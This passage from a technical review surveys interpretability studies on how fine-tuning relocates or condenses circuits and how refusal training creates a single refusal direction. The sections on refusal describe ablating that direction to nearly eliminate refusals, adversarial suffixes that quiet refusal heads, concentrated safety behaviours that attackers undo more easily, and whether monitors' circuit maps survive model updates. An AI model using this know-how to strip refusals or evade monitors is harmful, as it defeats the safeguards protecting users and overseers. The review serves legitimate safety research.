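For biology, targeting the located components instead of random ones increased forgetting by 2.0 points and retention by 1.6 points. For induction, the increases were 0.3 and 0.8 points. These results fit the explanation, and the biology circuit also has the smaller distances. But a two-point advantage is small even for facts, and with only one dataset of each kind, the gap between biology and induction could be due to something other than the difference between facts and skills.

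The table also shows that, oddly, freezing most of the model increased the measured distance in every case. This can happen because a frozen matrix still receives changed inputs from the trained ones, so its effect on the output changes even though its weights don't.

### What Circuit Distance can't tell apart

Chen and colleagues describe a large distance as migration to new components. But the formula adds up absolute changes in effect, and an edge's effect can change without any other edge taking over its job. Consider an invented circuit with three edges:

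| | Before training | Same edges, twice as strong | Partly relocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of edge 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Effect of edge 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Effect of edge 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Circuit Distance from before | – | 6 | 6 |

In the middle column, edges 1 and 2 produce the whole effect, in the same proportions as before. In the last column, edge 3 produces most of the effect that edge 1 had. Both columns have a distance of 6, and dividing both distances by the same scaling factor would leave them equal. Dividing each edge's effect by the circuit's total effect before comparing would give a distance of 0 for the stronger circuit and 1 for the relocated one.

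Sampling noise also adds to the distance. It probably adds more for attention, because in the skill tasks the attention rankings were less stable than the MLP rankings even within a single version of the model.

Measuring how much of the change is relocation requires knowing which components were replaced. Chen and colleagues write that the model replaced many critical components on a pronoun task it had largely mastered, but they again cite only distances as evidence. In a follow-up, *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026), three of the same researchers, Chen, Zhu and Wang, listed the 50 most important components of Mistral-7B before and after full fine-tuning on four tasks. Only 9 to 12 of the 50 components on the later list (18% to 24%) were also on the earlier one, although two random lists would share fewer than one on average.

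This is better evidence that the important components change. Resampling the prompts probably can't explain all of it, since Méloux and colleagues' resampled circuits overlapped far more, though in other models and with other methods. But a list of 50 may make the change look bigger than it is. The top 10 components accounted for nearly 90% of the total effect that Chen, Zhu and Wang estimated, so most of the other 40 matter little, and small changes could move them on or off the list. If the top 10 had stayed the same and the other 40 had all changed, the overlap would be 20%, in the middle of the observed range. Measuring the overlap for the top 10 alone would largely settle whether the important components changed.

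### New connections between old components

A third group, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), counted the parts that enter and leave the circuit in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They objected that earlier work had mostly studied tasks the model could already do, where fine-tuning has little to add. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem that Pythia-1.4B did badly on, including addition, number sequences and least common multiples. On sequences, for example, fine-tuning with one LoRA setting raised accuracy from 16% to 93%.

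At each checkpoint, the researchers kept the 5% of edges with the highest estimated effects. They counted how many edges and nodes (attention heads and MLP blocks) had entered or left the circuit since the previous checkpoint, as a share of the number in the original circuit. This share was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes, and both shares fell as training went on. The new nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Full fine-tuning gave much the same results as LoRA, and two larger models from other families also changed more in their edges than in their nodes.

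This count avoids the main problem with Circuit Distance, because doubling every effect would leave the top 5% of edges the same. But a node remains in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so edges would change faster than nodes in almost any reorganisation. A head with ten selected edges could lose nine of them, gain nine others and still count as unchanged. The finding is still useful for reading other studies, because it shows that a list of heads can look stable while the connections between them change a lot.

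Wang and colleagues also used the later circuit to guide training. They found the five layers whose edges changed most during a first round of fine-tuning, then repeated the fine-tuning from the start with larger LoRA matrices in those layers. On sequences this gave 92.2% accuracy, compared with 81.7% when they picked the five layers at random. On multiplication and division the gain was only half a percentage point. As with arithmetic in *Navigating by Old Maps*, they based the guidance on a model that had already been through the training.

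### How the two sets of results fit together

The studies that found circuits staying in place and those that found them moving measured different things. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old entity-tracking heads still worked in the fine-tuned models. They largely did, although the fine-tuned circuits also included many new heads. Circuit Distance would have counted those additions as a change, and a ranking might have placed some new heads above old ones. So an old circuit can keep working even when a before-and-after comparison finds large differences. Chen and colleagues didn't report how accurate the fine-tuned models were when reduced to their old circuits, which would be the most direct way to find out whether those circuits still worked.

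The number of components compared also matters. Gupta and Gupta found at least seven of the top eight heads unchanged, whereas Chen, Zhu and Wang compared the top 50 matrices. Both results could hold in the same model if a few strong components stay and many weak ones are replaced.

The training also differed. The entity-tracking models improved as a side effect of training on something else, whereas Chen and colleagues trained directly on the target task for ten epochs, which can be much more disruptive. In one run on induction, with no second task to preserve, accuracy started at 45%, fell to zero for three epochs and then recovered to 88%. Circuit Distance reached 1.25 after the first epoch and ended at 1.35. A model that loses a skill and relearns it has more opportunity to rebuild it elsewhere than one that improves gradually.

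How far a circuit moves probably depends most on what the model could do before fine-tuning. A model that can't yet do a task has no working circuit for it, so a map made before training may have little to do with the circuit that training builds. Chen and colleagues found smaller distances on tasks the model had already mastered. A monitor's old map is therefore more likely to hold for a behaviour the model already had than for one it learned in the update.

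### Reinforcement learning makes many edges stronger

Edges can grow stronger in place in real models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after a further stage of training. Three used online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new answers during training and learns from their scores. The fourth used DPO.

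They gave both versions of each model the same mathematics questions, and kept only questions that both answered correctly at similar length. For each edge they estimated how much removing it would change the loss on the model's own answer:

attribution ≈ −(gradient of the loss at the receiving component) · (output of the sending component)

They summarised these attributions with three measures. Intensity is the average absolute size of the attributions. Kurtosis is high when a few edges have extreme values and most are near zero. Entropy, which they call information complexity, is higher when the sizes are spread over more of the range.

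Online reinforcement learning generally raised intensity and lowered kurtosis. In the results for the longest stretch of each answer, which cover two of the three models, intensity rose by 2% to 20% and kurtosis fell by 13% to 38%, depending on the model and dataset. So the edges carried stronger signals on average and the extreme ones stood out less, which is what we mean here by more distributed computation. Entropy mostly rose too. After DPO, kurtosis also fell, but intensity and entropy showed no consistent trend.

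Zhang and colleagues think the difference comes from sampling, because online training exposes the model to many different solutions of its own, while DPO uses stored pairs of answers. Since they had only one DPO model, the difference could also come from that model or its training data. Their measures can detect strengthening and spreading but not relocation, which is the opposite weakness to Circuit Distance. If training swapped the attributions of two edges, all three figures would stay the same.

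Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly reproduced these results in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, programming and logic with two forms of reinforcement learning that differed only in one added penalty. Intensity rose and kurtosis fell for every method and dataset. Entropy stayed high in one model and nearly collapsed in the other, although their average accuracy was similar (41.7% and 40.4%). The evidence that reinforcement learning makes circuits more diverse is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the other two findings.

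Tan and colleagues also argue that a component can be very active without being responsible for what the model gained from training, since it might add a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that later layers don't use. They therefore scale a component's output slightly up or down and measure the change in the probability of a correct answer. Their objection is fair for measures of activity based on size alone, but it applies less well to Zhang and colleagues, whose attributions already use the gradient. The more relevant difference is that Zhang and colleagues measured effects on whatever the model had written, while Tan and colleagues used answers that a program had verified.

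### Predicting the later circuit

If the later map is the useful one, it would help to have it before training. Chen, Zhu and Wang try to predict it from the original model and a tiny trial run, which uses 1% of the training data for one epoch at 1% of the normal learning rate. The trial shows which way the weights start to move. The method then assumes that they keep going that way and estimates how each component's effect would change:

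*E*(later) ≈ *E*(now) + ½ [ *S*(θ) + *S*(θ + *K*Δθ) ] · *K*Δθ

Here *E* is the component's effect, Δθ is the change in the weights during the trial, and *K* is the number of times to repeat that step. *S* is the rate at which *E* changes as the weights move. The average of *S* at the start and end of the path approximates its value between them. The researchers do this for ten values of *K* and average the results.

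The predicted lists matched 28% to 36% of the fine-tuned model's top 50 components, up from 18% to 24% for a map of the original model, but still missed about two thirds of them. The lists also weren't predicted entirely in advance, because the researchers chose the range of *K* for each task by checking which values best matched a fully fine-tuned model. The best values were below 10 for tasks the model could partly do and between 10 and 80 for tasks where it started near zero, which again suggests that circuits change more when the model has more to learn.

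The gains were much larger for training. The next table gives accuracy on arithmetic when the researchers used different maps to decide what to train. In the first version, they trained only the top 20% of individual weights. In the second, they gave larger LoRA matrices to the more important components.

| Basis for the choice | Individual weights | Components, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7% | 71.8% |
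| Random | 43.8% | 76.4% |
| Map of the original model | 55.8% | 83.5% |
| Map of the trial model | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| Predicted map | 98.8% | 100.0% |

Here the original map beat a random choice by 7 to 12 points, so the tie in *Navigating by Old Maps* doesn't hold for every version of arithmetic or every way of training. More surprisingly, the trial model's map guided LoRA training almost as well as the predicted map, yet it matched the final circuit no better than the original map did (18% to 22%) on the four tasks where the researchers measured overlap. A map can evidently be good for choosing what to train without showing where the circuit will end up, perhaps because it picks out weights that learn quickly. This also weakens the earlier argument that a later map must be more accurate because it guides training better. Someone maintaining a monitor has less need to predict the final circuit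 anyway, since they can map the updated model before putting the monitor back into use.

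## Training a model to use a smaller circuit

The circuits in the last section moved as a side effect of learning a task. Senthil Kumar instead trained models to carry a chosen behaviour through as few connections as possible while keeping their outputs nearly the same. This method, Circuit Condensation, is the clearest case of training that concentrates a circuit on purpose. It is useful because ordinary circuit discovery often returns hundreds of connections, too many to check thoroughly.

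### How Circuit Condensation works

The method starts with every edge open and a new LoRA adapter that has no effect yet. Each edge has a gate *z*, which is 1 when the edge is open and 0 when it is closed. A component's input is a sum over all the earlier components:

input = Σ [ *z* · *a* + (1 − *z*) · *ã* ]

Here *a* is an earlier component's activation on the clean prompt and *ã* is its activation on the corrupted one, so a closed edge still carries a signal, but from the wrong prompt. Each round has four steps:

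1. Rank the open edges by a gradient estimate of how much closing each one would change the output.
2. Close the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's output.
4. Test the result on held-out prompts. If it passes, keep the cut and start the next round. If it fails, undo the cut and try one half as large, down to 5% of the open edges.

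The test enforces the constraints in this objective:

minimise the number of open edges, subject to
- accuracy on the behaviour ≥ accuracy with every edge open − 0.05
- perplexity on other text ≤ 1.05 × the original model's perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the second constraint limits damage to the model's general ability. The adapted model must also pass the accuracy test with every edge open.

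In the third step, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities *p* and the pruned model's probabilities *q*:

KL = Σ *p*(token) · log [ *p*(token) / *q*(token) ]

The adapter is trained to make the pruned model's probabilities match the original model's, by minimising the KL divergence between them. Training on the right answers would be simpler, but the adapter could then learn the task afresh through whichever edges survived, and the small circuit would reveal little about the original model. Suppose the right answer is "Anna", and the original gives "Anna" a probability of 70% and "Tom" 25%. Training on the right answer would push "Anna" towards 100%, whereas the KL divergence is lowest when the pruned model also gives 70% and 25%. The pruned model therefore has to reproduce the original's mistakes too. Matching the probabilities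 makes relearning less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two different computations can produce the same probabilities.

### Smaller circuits in 30 of 32 settings

Senthil Kumar tried the method on four behaviours in eight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3-4B, with three random seeds for each of the 32 combinations. In 30 of the combinations, the condensed circuits had fewer edges than those found by the best published search method that leaves the weights unchanged. The condensed circuits were 8.1 times smaller on average, and 316 times smaller in the most extreme run.

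To check that the adapted models depend on these circuits, Senthil Kumar opened every edge, then closed only the edges of the condensed circuit. The right-hand columns of the table give the median accuracy before and after closing those edges, and the accuracy after closing the same number of random edges.

| Behaviour | Average reduction | Runs with a smaller circuit | All edges open | Circuit closed | Random edges closed |
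|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 17.7× | 24 of 24 | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 18.2× | 24 of 24 | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 5.1× | 21 of 24 | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Naming the next argument in Python documentation | 2.7× | 19 of 24 | 100% | 0% | 97% |

(Accuracy can fall below guessing because the closed edges carry signals from a prompt with another answer.)

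The two exceptions were Python documentation in Qwen3-0.6B, where the condensed circuit had 1,877 edges against 798 for the baseline, and agreement in GPT-2, where it had 453 against 240. On these two behaviours, the perplexity limit tended to stop the pruning early. The limit rarely stopped it in the two Gemma models, where the circuits for some tasks had three or four edges. Excluding the Gemma models, the average reduction is 5.8 times.

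The method needs both pruning and weight updates. To test whether the search alone explained the gain, Senthil Kumar ran the same loop without updating any weights. This produced larger circuits than the full method in 29 of 32 settings, 7.4 times larger on average. Training the adapter without pruning any edges didn't concentrate the behaviour either.

The effect was also specific to the chosen behaviour. Senthil Kumar ran an ordinary circuit search on the adapted models. The circuits it found for indirect object identification were typically 16 times smaller than in the original models, but only when the training had condensed that behaviour. Circuits for the other behaviours typically stayed the same size.

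### What a circuit's size depends on

Training can therefore shrink the circuit a behaviour uses. Even ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the task, followed by an ordinary search, gave circuits about half as large as those in the original models. This is the opposite of the spreading that Zhang and colleagues saw after online reinforcement learning, although the tasks and models also differed.

Circuit Condensation does not always find the smallest circuit that works. Senthil Kumar also trained the gates and the adapter together, with a penalty on open edges and no rounds of pruning. This method found no acceptable circuit in 20 of the 32 settings, but for indirect object identification in GPT-2 it found one with 5 edges, where Circuit Condensation had kept 58.

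In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) found that training can change a circuit's size even when it isn't designed to. Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 small on a billion tokens of web text, one normally and the other with adversarial training, which adds inputs that an algorithm has slightly altered to make the model's predictions as bad as possible. Both copies were over 99% accurate on indirect object identification. The table shows how many edges a circuit needed to recover a given share of the model's preference for the right name.

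| Share recovered | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Adversarial training made the circuit eight times smaller at the strictest threshold and seems to have made it larger at 70%. It made no difference at 85%, though this tie is approximate because Elimadi tried only certain sizes. The reductions at 90% and 95% also appeared with weaker adversarial training and with a second set of web text. So a claim that training shrank a circuit means little without the threshold. Circuit Condensation uses a fairly lenient one, since the right answer only has to outrank a few alternatives. When Senthil Kumar changed the tolerance to 90% of full accuracy, the condensed circuits were still smaller in 88 of 96 runs, but this test is also based on the number of right answers, not on how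 strongly the model prefers them.

### The original model or the adapted one

A condensed circuit is strictly a circuit of the adapted model, so anyone who wants to use it to understand a model already in service needs to know whether it also describes the original. Its edges are mostly not new. In the median setting, an ordinary circuit from the original model contained every edge of the condensed circuit, but would have contained only 8% of the edges in a random set of the same size as the condensed circuit. By this measure, condensation concentrates a behaviour where it was already computed rather than moving it elsewhere.

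For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the condensed circuit can be compared with an independent account by Wang and colleagues (2023), who described the roles of 26 heads. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of them with documented roles. An ordinary circuit of the same accuracy has 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 documented ones and 36 with no documented role. The condensed circuit is therefore easier to read, but it leaves out 9 heads that belong to the published mechanism. For this reason, Senthil Kumar calls it a sufficient subcircuit and not a reconstruction.

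In the published account, some heads send later heads a signal that marks which name to avoid. Another test replaced that signal with one from another prompt, which should change the answer in a predictable way if the account is right. The answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 74% in the ordinary circuit and 65% in the whole original model. This supports the account of what the condensed circuit does, but suggests that the original model follows it less closely, probably because it has other routes to the answer that the condensed circuit lacks.

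The condensed circuit's outputs match the original model's fairly well. Across all runs, the circuit produced the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. The median KL divergence was 0.215, which roughly means that the circuit assigned about 80% as much probability as the original did to the tokens the original would generate.

Senthil Kumar also tested whether a circuit's margin, meaning how strongly it favoured one answer over the alternatives, could predict the original model's mistakes. In the 11 settings with enough errors to test, the condensed circuit's margin had a median AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an ordinary circuit cut to the same number of edges, and it did better in 10 of the 11. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training had taught the condensed circuit to imitate the original model's outputs, and the cut had left the ordinary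 circuit too small to do the task well. At full size, the ordinary circuits reached 0.981.

The adapted model is also slightly worse in general. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles that the acceptance test didn't use, was 9% higher at the median and about 70% higher at worst. The edge count also omits the adapter, which increases the model's parameter count by 1% to 2% and affects every layer. The adapter cannot do the task alone, since accuracy drops to chance or below when every edge is closed. But a circuit with three edges may still involve complicated computation inside the components it connects.

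### Sparse attention and sparse weights

Circuit Condensation needs a target behaviour, but *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) simplifies a model's attention without one. The method gives every link between two tokens an on-off gate, then fine-tunes the model to use as few links as possible while keeping its prediction loss near the original's. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its links, with its loss rising from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B ended up using 0.44%, with its loss rising from 2.25 to about 2.29.

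Circuits for particular tasks shrank too, although the training had not targeted them. The circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. For example, the circuit GPT-2 used to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence shrank from 61 heads to 9. The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in links, because a model that has switched off over 99% of its links will almost inevitably have circuits with fewer links. The figures of 97 and 316 aren't comparable, because these links join tokens, whereas Senthil Kumar's edges join components.

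In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models from scratch on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. These models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same prediction loss. The team could explain some of them completely, such as one with 9 edges that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. But weight sparsity reduces capability for a given model size, and the team had trouble scaling the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

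### Easier inspection against dependence on few parts

A researcher can test all 8,192 subsets of the edges in a 13-edge circuit, but can't test all 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets in a 400-edge one. Senthil Kumar tested every subset for 19 condensed circuits and found that 11 contained no smaller subset that still worked. Most of the other eight had one to three edges they didn't need.

A circuit with no spare edges has no backup when one edge is closed. In condensed circuits of at most eight edges, closing any single edge typically lowered accuracy by at least five points. In the ordinary circuits, typically no single edge had that large an effect. Makou and colleagues cite evidence that Llama-2 7B also has the redundancy known from GPT-2. The condensed circuit for indirect object identification dropped three of the eight heads known to act as backups. Those heads are still in the adapted model, but when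 Senthil Kumar closed the condensed circuit and left everything else open, the rest of the model did not restore the behaviour.

A safety behaviour that depends on few parameters gives an attacker less to disable. Lin, He and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, and they found that fine-tuned behaviours packed into few parameters were easier to undo than ones spread across the network.

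Inspecting a model can reveal weaknesses for a defender to fix or an attacker to exploit. Gao and colleagues studied how one of their models counts nested brackets and saw that it averages a signal over the whole text. They correctly predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

A small circuit may also work for fewer phrasings of a task than it appears to. Wu and colleagues found that the weight-sparse models still used different circuits for different phrasings of the same task. These circuits overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the overlap isn't good evidence that the models had merged the circuits for different phrasings. Senthil Kumar tested each condensed circuit on new prompts built from the same templates, which doesn't show how well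 it would work on other wording.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on whether a developer deploys the condensed model or only studies it. If the developer condenses a copy just to study it, the copy's fragility is harmless, but the findings are useful only as far as the copy resembles the original. If the developer deploys the condensed model, the resemblance matters less, and the fragility and loss of general ability matter more. A monitor on the deployed model could cover most of the behaviour by watching a few components, but Senthil Kumar didn't fine-tune the condensed models further, so it is unknown whether the behaviour would stay concentrated after an update. The four behaviours are simple completions with a single-token answer, and none is a safety behaviour such as refusal.

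## How refusal training shapes the refusal direction

Ordinary safety training also concentrates refusal, although it isn't designed to. In many chat models, the contributions to a refusal add up along one direction in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. This differs from a condensed circuit because many attention heads and MLP blocks can still contribute.

### One direction in thirteen chat models

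In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They subtracted the average activation on the harmless instructions from the average on the harmful ones to get the refusal direction, *r*. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to one request, such as its length or subject, and leaves what separates the two groups. Each layer and token position gives a slightly different vector, so they used a separate set of prompts to choose one vector per model.

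Any two groups of prompts differ along some direction, so the existence of *r* shows little by itself. Arditi and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on *r* by removing the part along *r* from every activation. They also added *r* to the activations on harmless instructions to see whether that was enough to cause a refusal.

The experiments covered 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. These models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and removing the refusal direction nearly eliminated those refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction also had a small effect beyond refusal. It consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, though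 it barely changed most models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics.

Several components also contribute to the refusal direction. In Qwen 1.8B, the researchers examined the eight attention heads that write most strongly to it. An adversarial suffix, a string of odd text that stops the model from refusing, made these heads attend less to the harmful instruction and write less along the direction.

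Arditi and colleagues present their result as proof that a refusal direction exists, and say that its meaning remains unclear. It might represent harm or danger, which then leads the model to refuse. Later work suggests that it is not the only such direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, and removing one left other components of refusal in place. Yet steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a shared core of features, with additional features that shape the style of each kind.

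In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT: refusing harmful requests and refusing questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Switching off the 250 features most aligned with harmful requests cut refusal of those requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused every question about itself. Switching off the features aligned with questions about the model cut refusal of those questions from 100% to 35% and left refusal of harmful requests at 95%.

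These figures rest on 10 to 20 prompts each. Khindkar and Povarova also argue from geometry that the single refusal direction is a mixture of several parts, but this argument is less convincing. They used ten prompts per category to fit one of the directions they compared, and with so few prompts in a space of 3,584 dimensions, many different directions separate the groups perfectly. For harmful requests alone, one direction remains a good approximation in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested.

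### What carries over from the base model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares pretrained base models with their fine-tuned versions. It covers factual knowledge, truthfulness and refusal, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families.

In the knowledge experiments, the models judged statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Patching activations from a true statement into a false one that differed only in its subject produced a map of which layers and tokens changed the verdict. On seven datasets, the maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version had correlations of at least 0.98. However, each point on a map covers a whole layer at one token, so heads within a layer could have swapped roles without the map showing it. Activations from the base model also worked when patched into the fine-tuned models, but the reverse often failed, which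 suggests that training kept the old encoding of facts and added new ones.

The truthfulness direction also carried over from the base model to the instruct model. Du and colleagues used the difference between average activations on true and false statements as a probe. On six datasets, the base model's probe classified the instruct model's activations with 81% to 99% accuracy, always within 4 percentage points of the instruct model's own probe. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model's activations flipped its answers between true and false about as well as adding the instruct model's own direction.

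The results for refusal were different. The next table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused after the researchers removed a direction taken from that model or another one. The supervised model is Tulu-3-8B after its first stage of fine-tuning.

| Direction removed | Base model | Supervised model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| The model's own | 17% | 79% | 1% |
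| The base model's | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| The supervised model's | – | 79% | 36% |

Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction almost stopped it from refusing, but removing the base model's direction made hardly any difference. The same was true in Gemma-2-9B, where refusal fell from 98% to 0% without the model's own direction and to 87% without the base model's. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters was an exception, because removing the base model's direction cut its refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% that remained without its own. The supervised Llama model was another exception. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with only 8% for the instruct model.

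Part of the mismatch in Llama could come from the measurement. Du and colleagues took each model's direction at the token position where it worked best, and this position differed between the three Llama versions. The difference in position can't be the whole explanation, because in Gemma they used the same layer and position for both versions and the base model's direction still failed. A simpler reason may be that the base model refuses rarely, at a rate of 21%, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests may reflect the content of the requests more than refusal.

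Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tracked the refusal direction through the released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The base model rarely refused, and removing its direction had almost no effect. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the model had a direction whose removal reduced refusal, and this direction stayed closely aligned with the final one through DPO and reinforcement learning. Removing it reduced refusal more in the later checkpoints. The table above shows the same pattern, with refusal falling by 20 points in the supervised model and 97 in the instruct model. Supervised training therefore seems to set the direction, and refusal comes to depend on it more during later training. Consistent with this, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, found that supervised fine-tuning changed the internal geometry of repetition and sycophancy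 much more than reward-based training did.

Neither set of checkpoints can isolate the cause, because the stages differ in both data and training method. The two Llama models aren't successive stages, since the Allen Institute and Meta trained them separately from the same base. It is therefore more surprising that the supervised model's direction works so well in the instruct model, which shows that the two developers' refusal training led to partly the same direction.

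### Why refusals share a direction

Harmful requests cover very different subjects, yet refusing them depends on one direction. Labunets traces this to the training data, in which refusals tend to begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry".

Suppose that a model is learning to begin its answer with the token *r*. The training loss is −log *p*(*r*), where *p*(*r*) is the probability the model gives that token. Each token *k* in the vocabulary has a vector *w*ₖ, and the model scores the token by taking the dot product of *w*ₖ with the final activation *h*. The loss falls fastest when *h* moves in this direction:

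*w*ᵣ − Σ *p*(*k*) · *w*ₖ, summed over all tokens *k*

Training pushes the activation towards the vector of the desired opening token and away from the average vector of the tokens the model currently predicts. If every refusal opens with "I", training on a request about explosives and training on a request about fraud both push the activation towards the same vector.

To measure how concentrated such pushes are, Labunets uses stable rank. Put one vector in each row of a matrix *M*. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how strongly the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the strongest. Then

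stable rank of *M* = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If all the rows point the same way, only σ₁ is above zero and the stable rank is 1. If the rows extend equally along *k* perpendicular directions, the stable rank is *k*. Ordinary rank counts every independent direction in which the rows extend, however slightly, whereas stable rank gives little weight to directions in which they extend only slightly. For example, a matrix with squared singular values of 90, 5 and 5 has rank 3 but a stable rank of 100/90, or about 1.1.

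The next step is to apply this to the openings. Take *N* refusals and make a matrix *E* with a row for each refusal and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. No refusal has two first tokens, so the columns are perpendicular to one another, and the squared length of each column is the number of refusals that start with its token. These counts are therefore the squared singular values. They add up to *N*, and the largest is the count of the commonest opening, so

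stable rank of *E* = *N* / (count of the commonest opening) = 1 / (share of the commonest opening)

If 100 refusals all begin alike, the stable rank is 100/100 = 1. If they are spread as evenly as possible over 16 openings, the most common openings occur 7 times each, and the stable rank is 100/7, or about 14.3. It reaches 16 only if the number of refusals is a multiple of 16. If 60 of the 100 begin alike, the stable rank is 100/60, or about 1.7, however varied the other 40 are. Adding a few unusual refusals to a repetitive dataset would therefore hardly change the stable rank.

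The formula is exact for the openings but not for the gradients inside the model. The gradient at the last layer also depends on the model's existing predictions, and it changes again as it is backpropagated through the earlier layers. Labunets therefore tested the idea on OLMo-2 1B Instruct, using 80 harmful prompts and between 1 and 16 possible openings. In the middle and later layers, the stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings.

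Labunets also simulated one small training step for each prompt and measured how the activations would change. Steps towards a refusal and steps towards other text moved the activations opposite ways along the refusal direction. In a middle layer, the main axis of these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. First tokens thus account for a fair part of the direction, but later tokens and other features of training must matter too.

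### Training with eight and sixteen openings

If repetition causes the concentration, more varied refusals should make a model depend less on one direction. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with five sets of refusals, which used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings about equally often. Five copies of OLMo-2 1B Instruct learned to refuse the questions, each from a different set. Harmless questions were useful because the model didn't already refuse them.

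Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction reduced their refusal rate less. Labunets also repeated the removal throughout training for the copies with 8 and 16 openings. The refusal rate fell by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

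On 40 questions, these drops correspond to 22 and 15 refusals, a difference of only seven. In both copies, removing the direction had its largest effects during a short period of training and smaller effects later, even though the openings in the data stayed the same. So something besides the variety of the openings also affects how much refusal depends on one direction.

The evidence also comes from one small model that had learned to refuse harmful requests before the experiment. The derivation covers only supervised training on the first token, and Labunets tested each direction on the same prompts used to estimate it. Varied openings might leave refusal dependent on a few directions instead of one. Labunets didn't test removing several at once and doubts that variety alone would be a complete defence.

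### Three ways of teaching refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught refusal in three ways to each of the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Imitation training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Reasoning training was also supervised, but each answer began with an explanation of why the request was safe or harmful. Preference training used odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers without the frozen reference model that DPO needs.

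Each cell below gives the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded, followed by the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56% / 6% | 59% / 0% | 51% / 17% |
| Imitation | 48% / 60% | 44% / 36% | 35% / 62% |
| Reasoning | 45% / 43% | 39% / 1% | 37% / 24% |
| Preference | 22% / 34% | 3% / 32% | 19% / 32% |

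Preference training blocked the most attacks, but this could be partly because it used different data. It used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, whereas imitation and reasoning training used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts.

In all three architectures, training turned the refusal direction away from the base model's, as Du and colleagues also found. The directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the one from reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, after imitation or preference training, the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations from about layer 22, then shrank towards the final layers. After reasoning training, it grew gradually through the whole network. In Gemma, however, the direction after preference training kept growing in the late layers.

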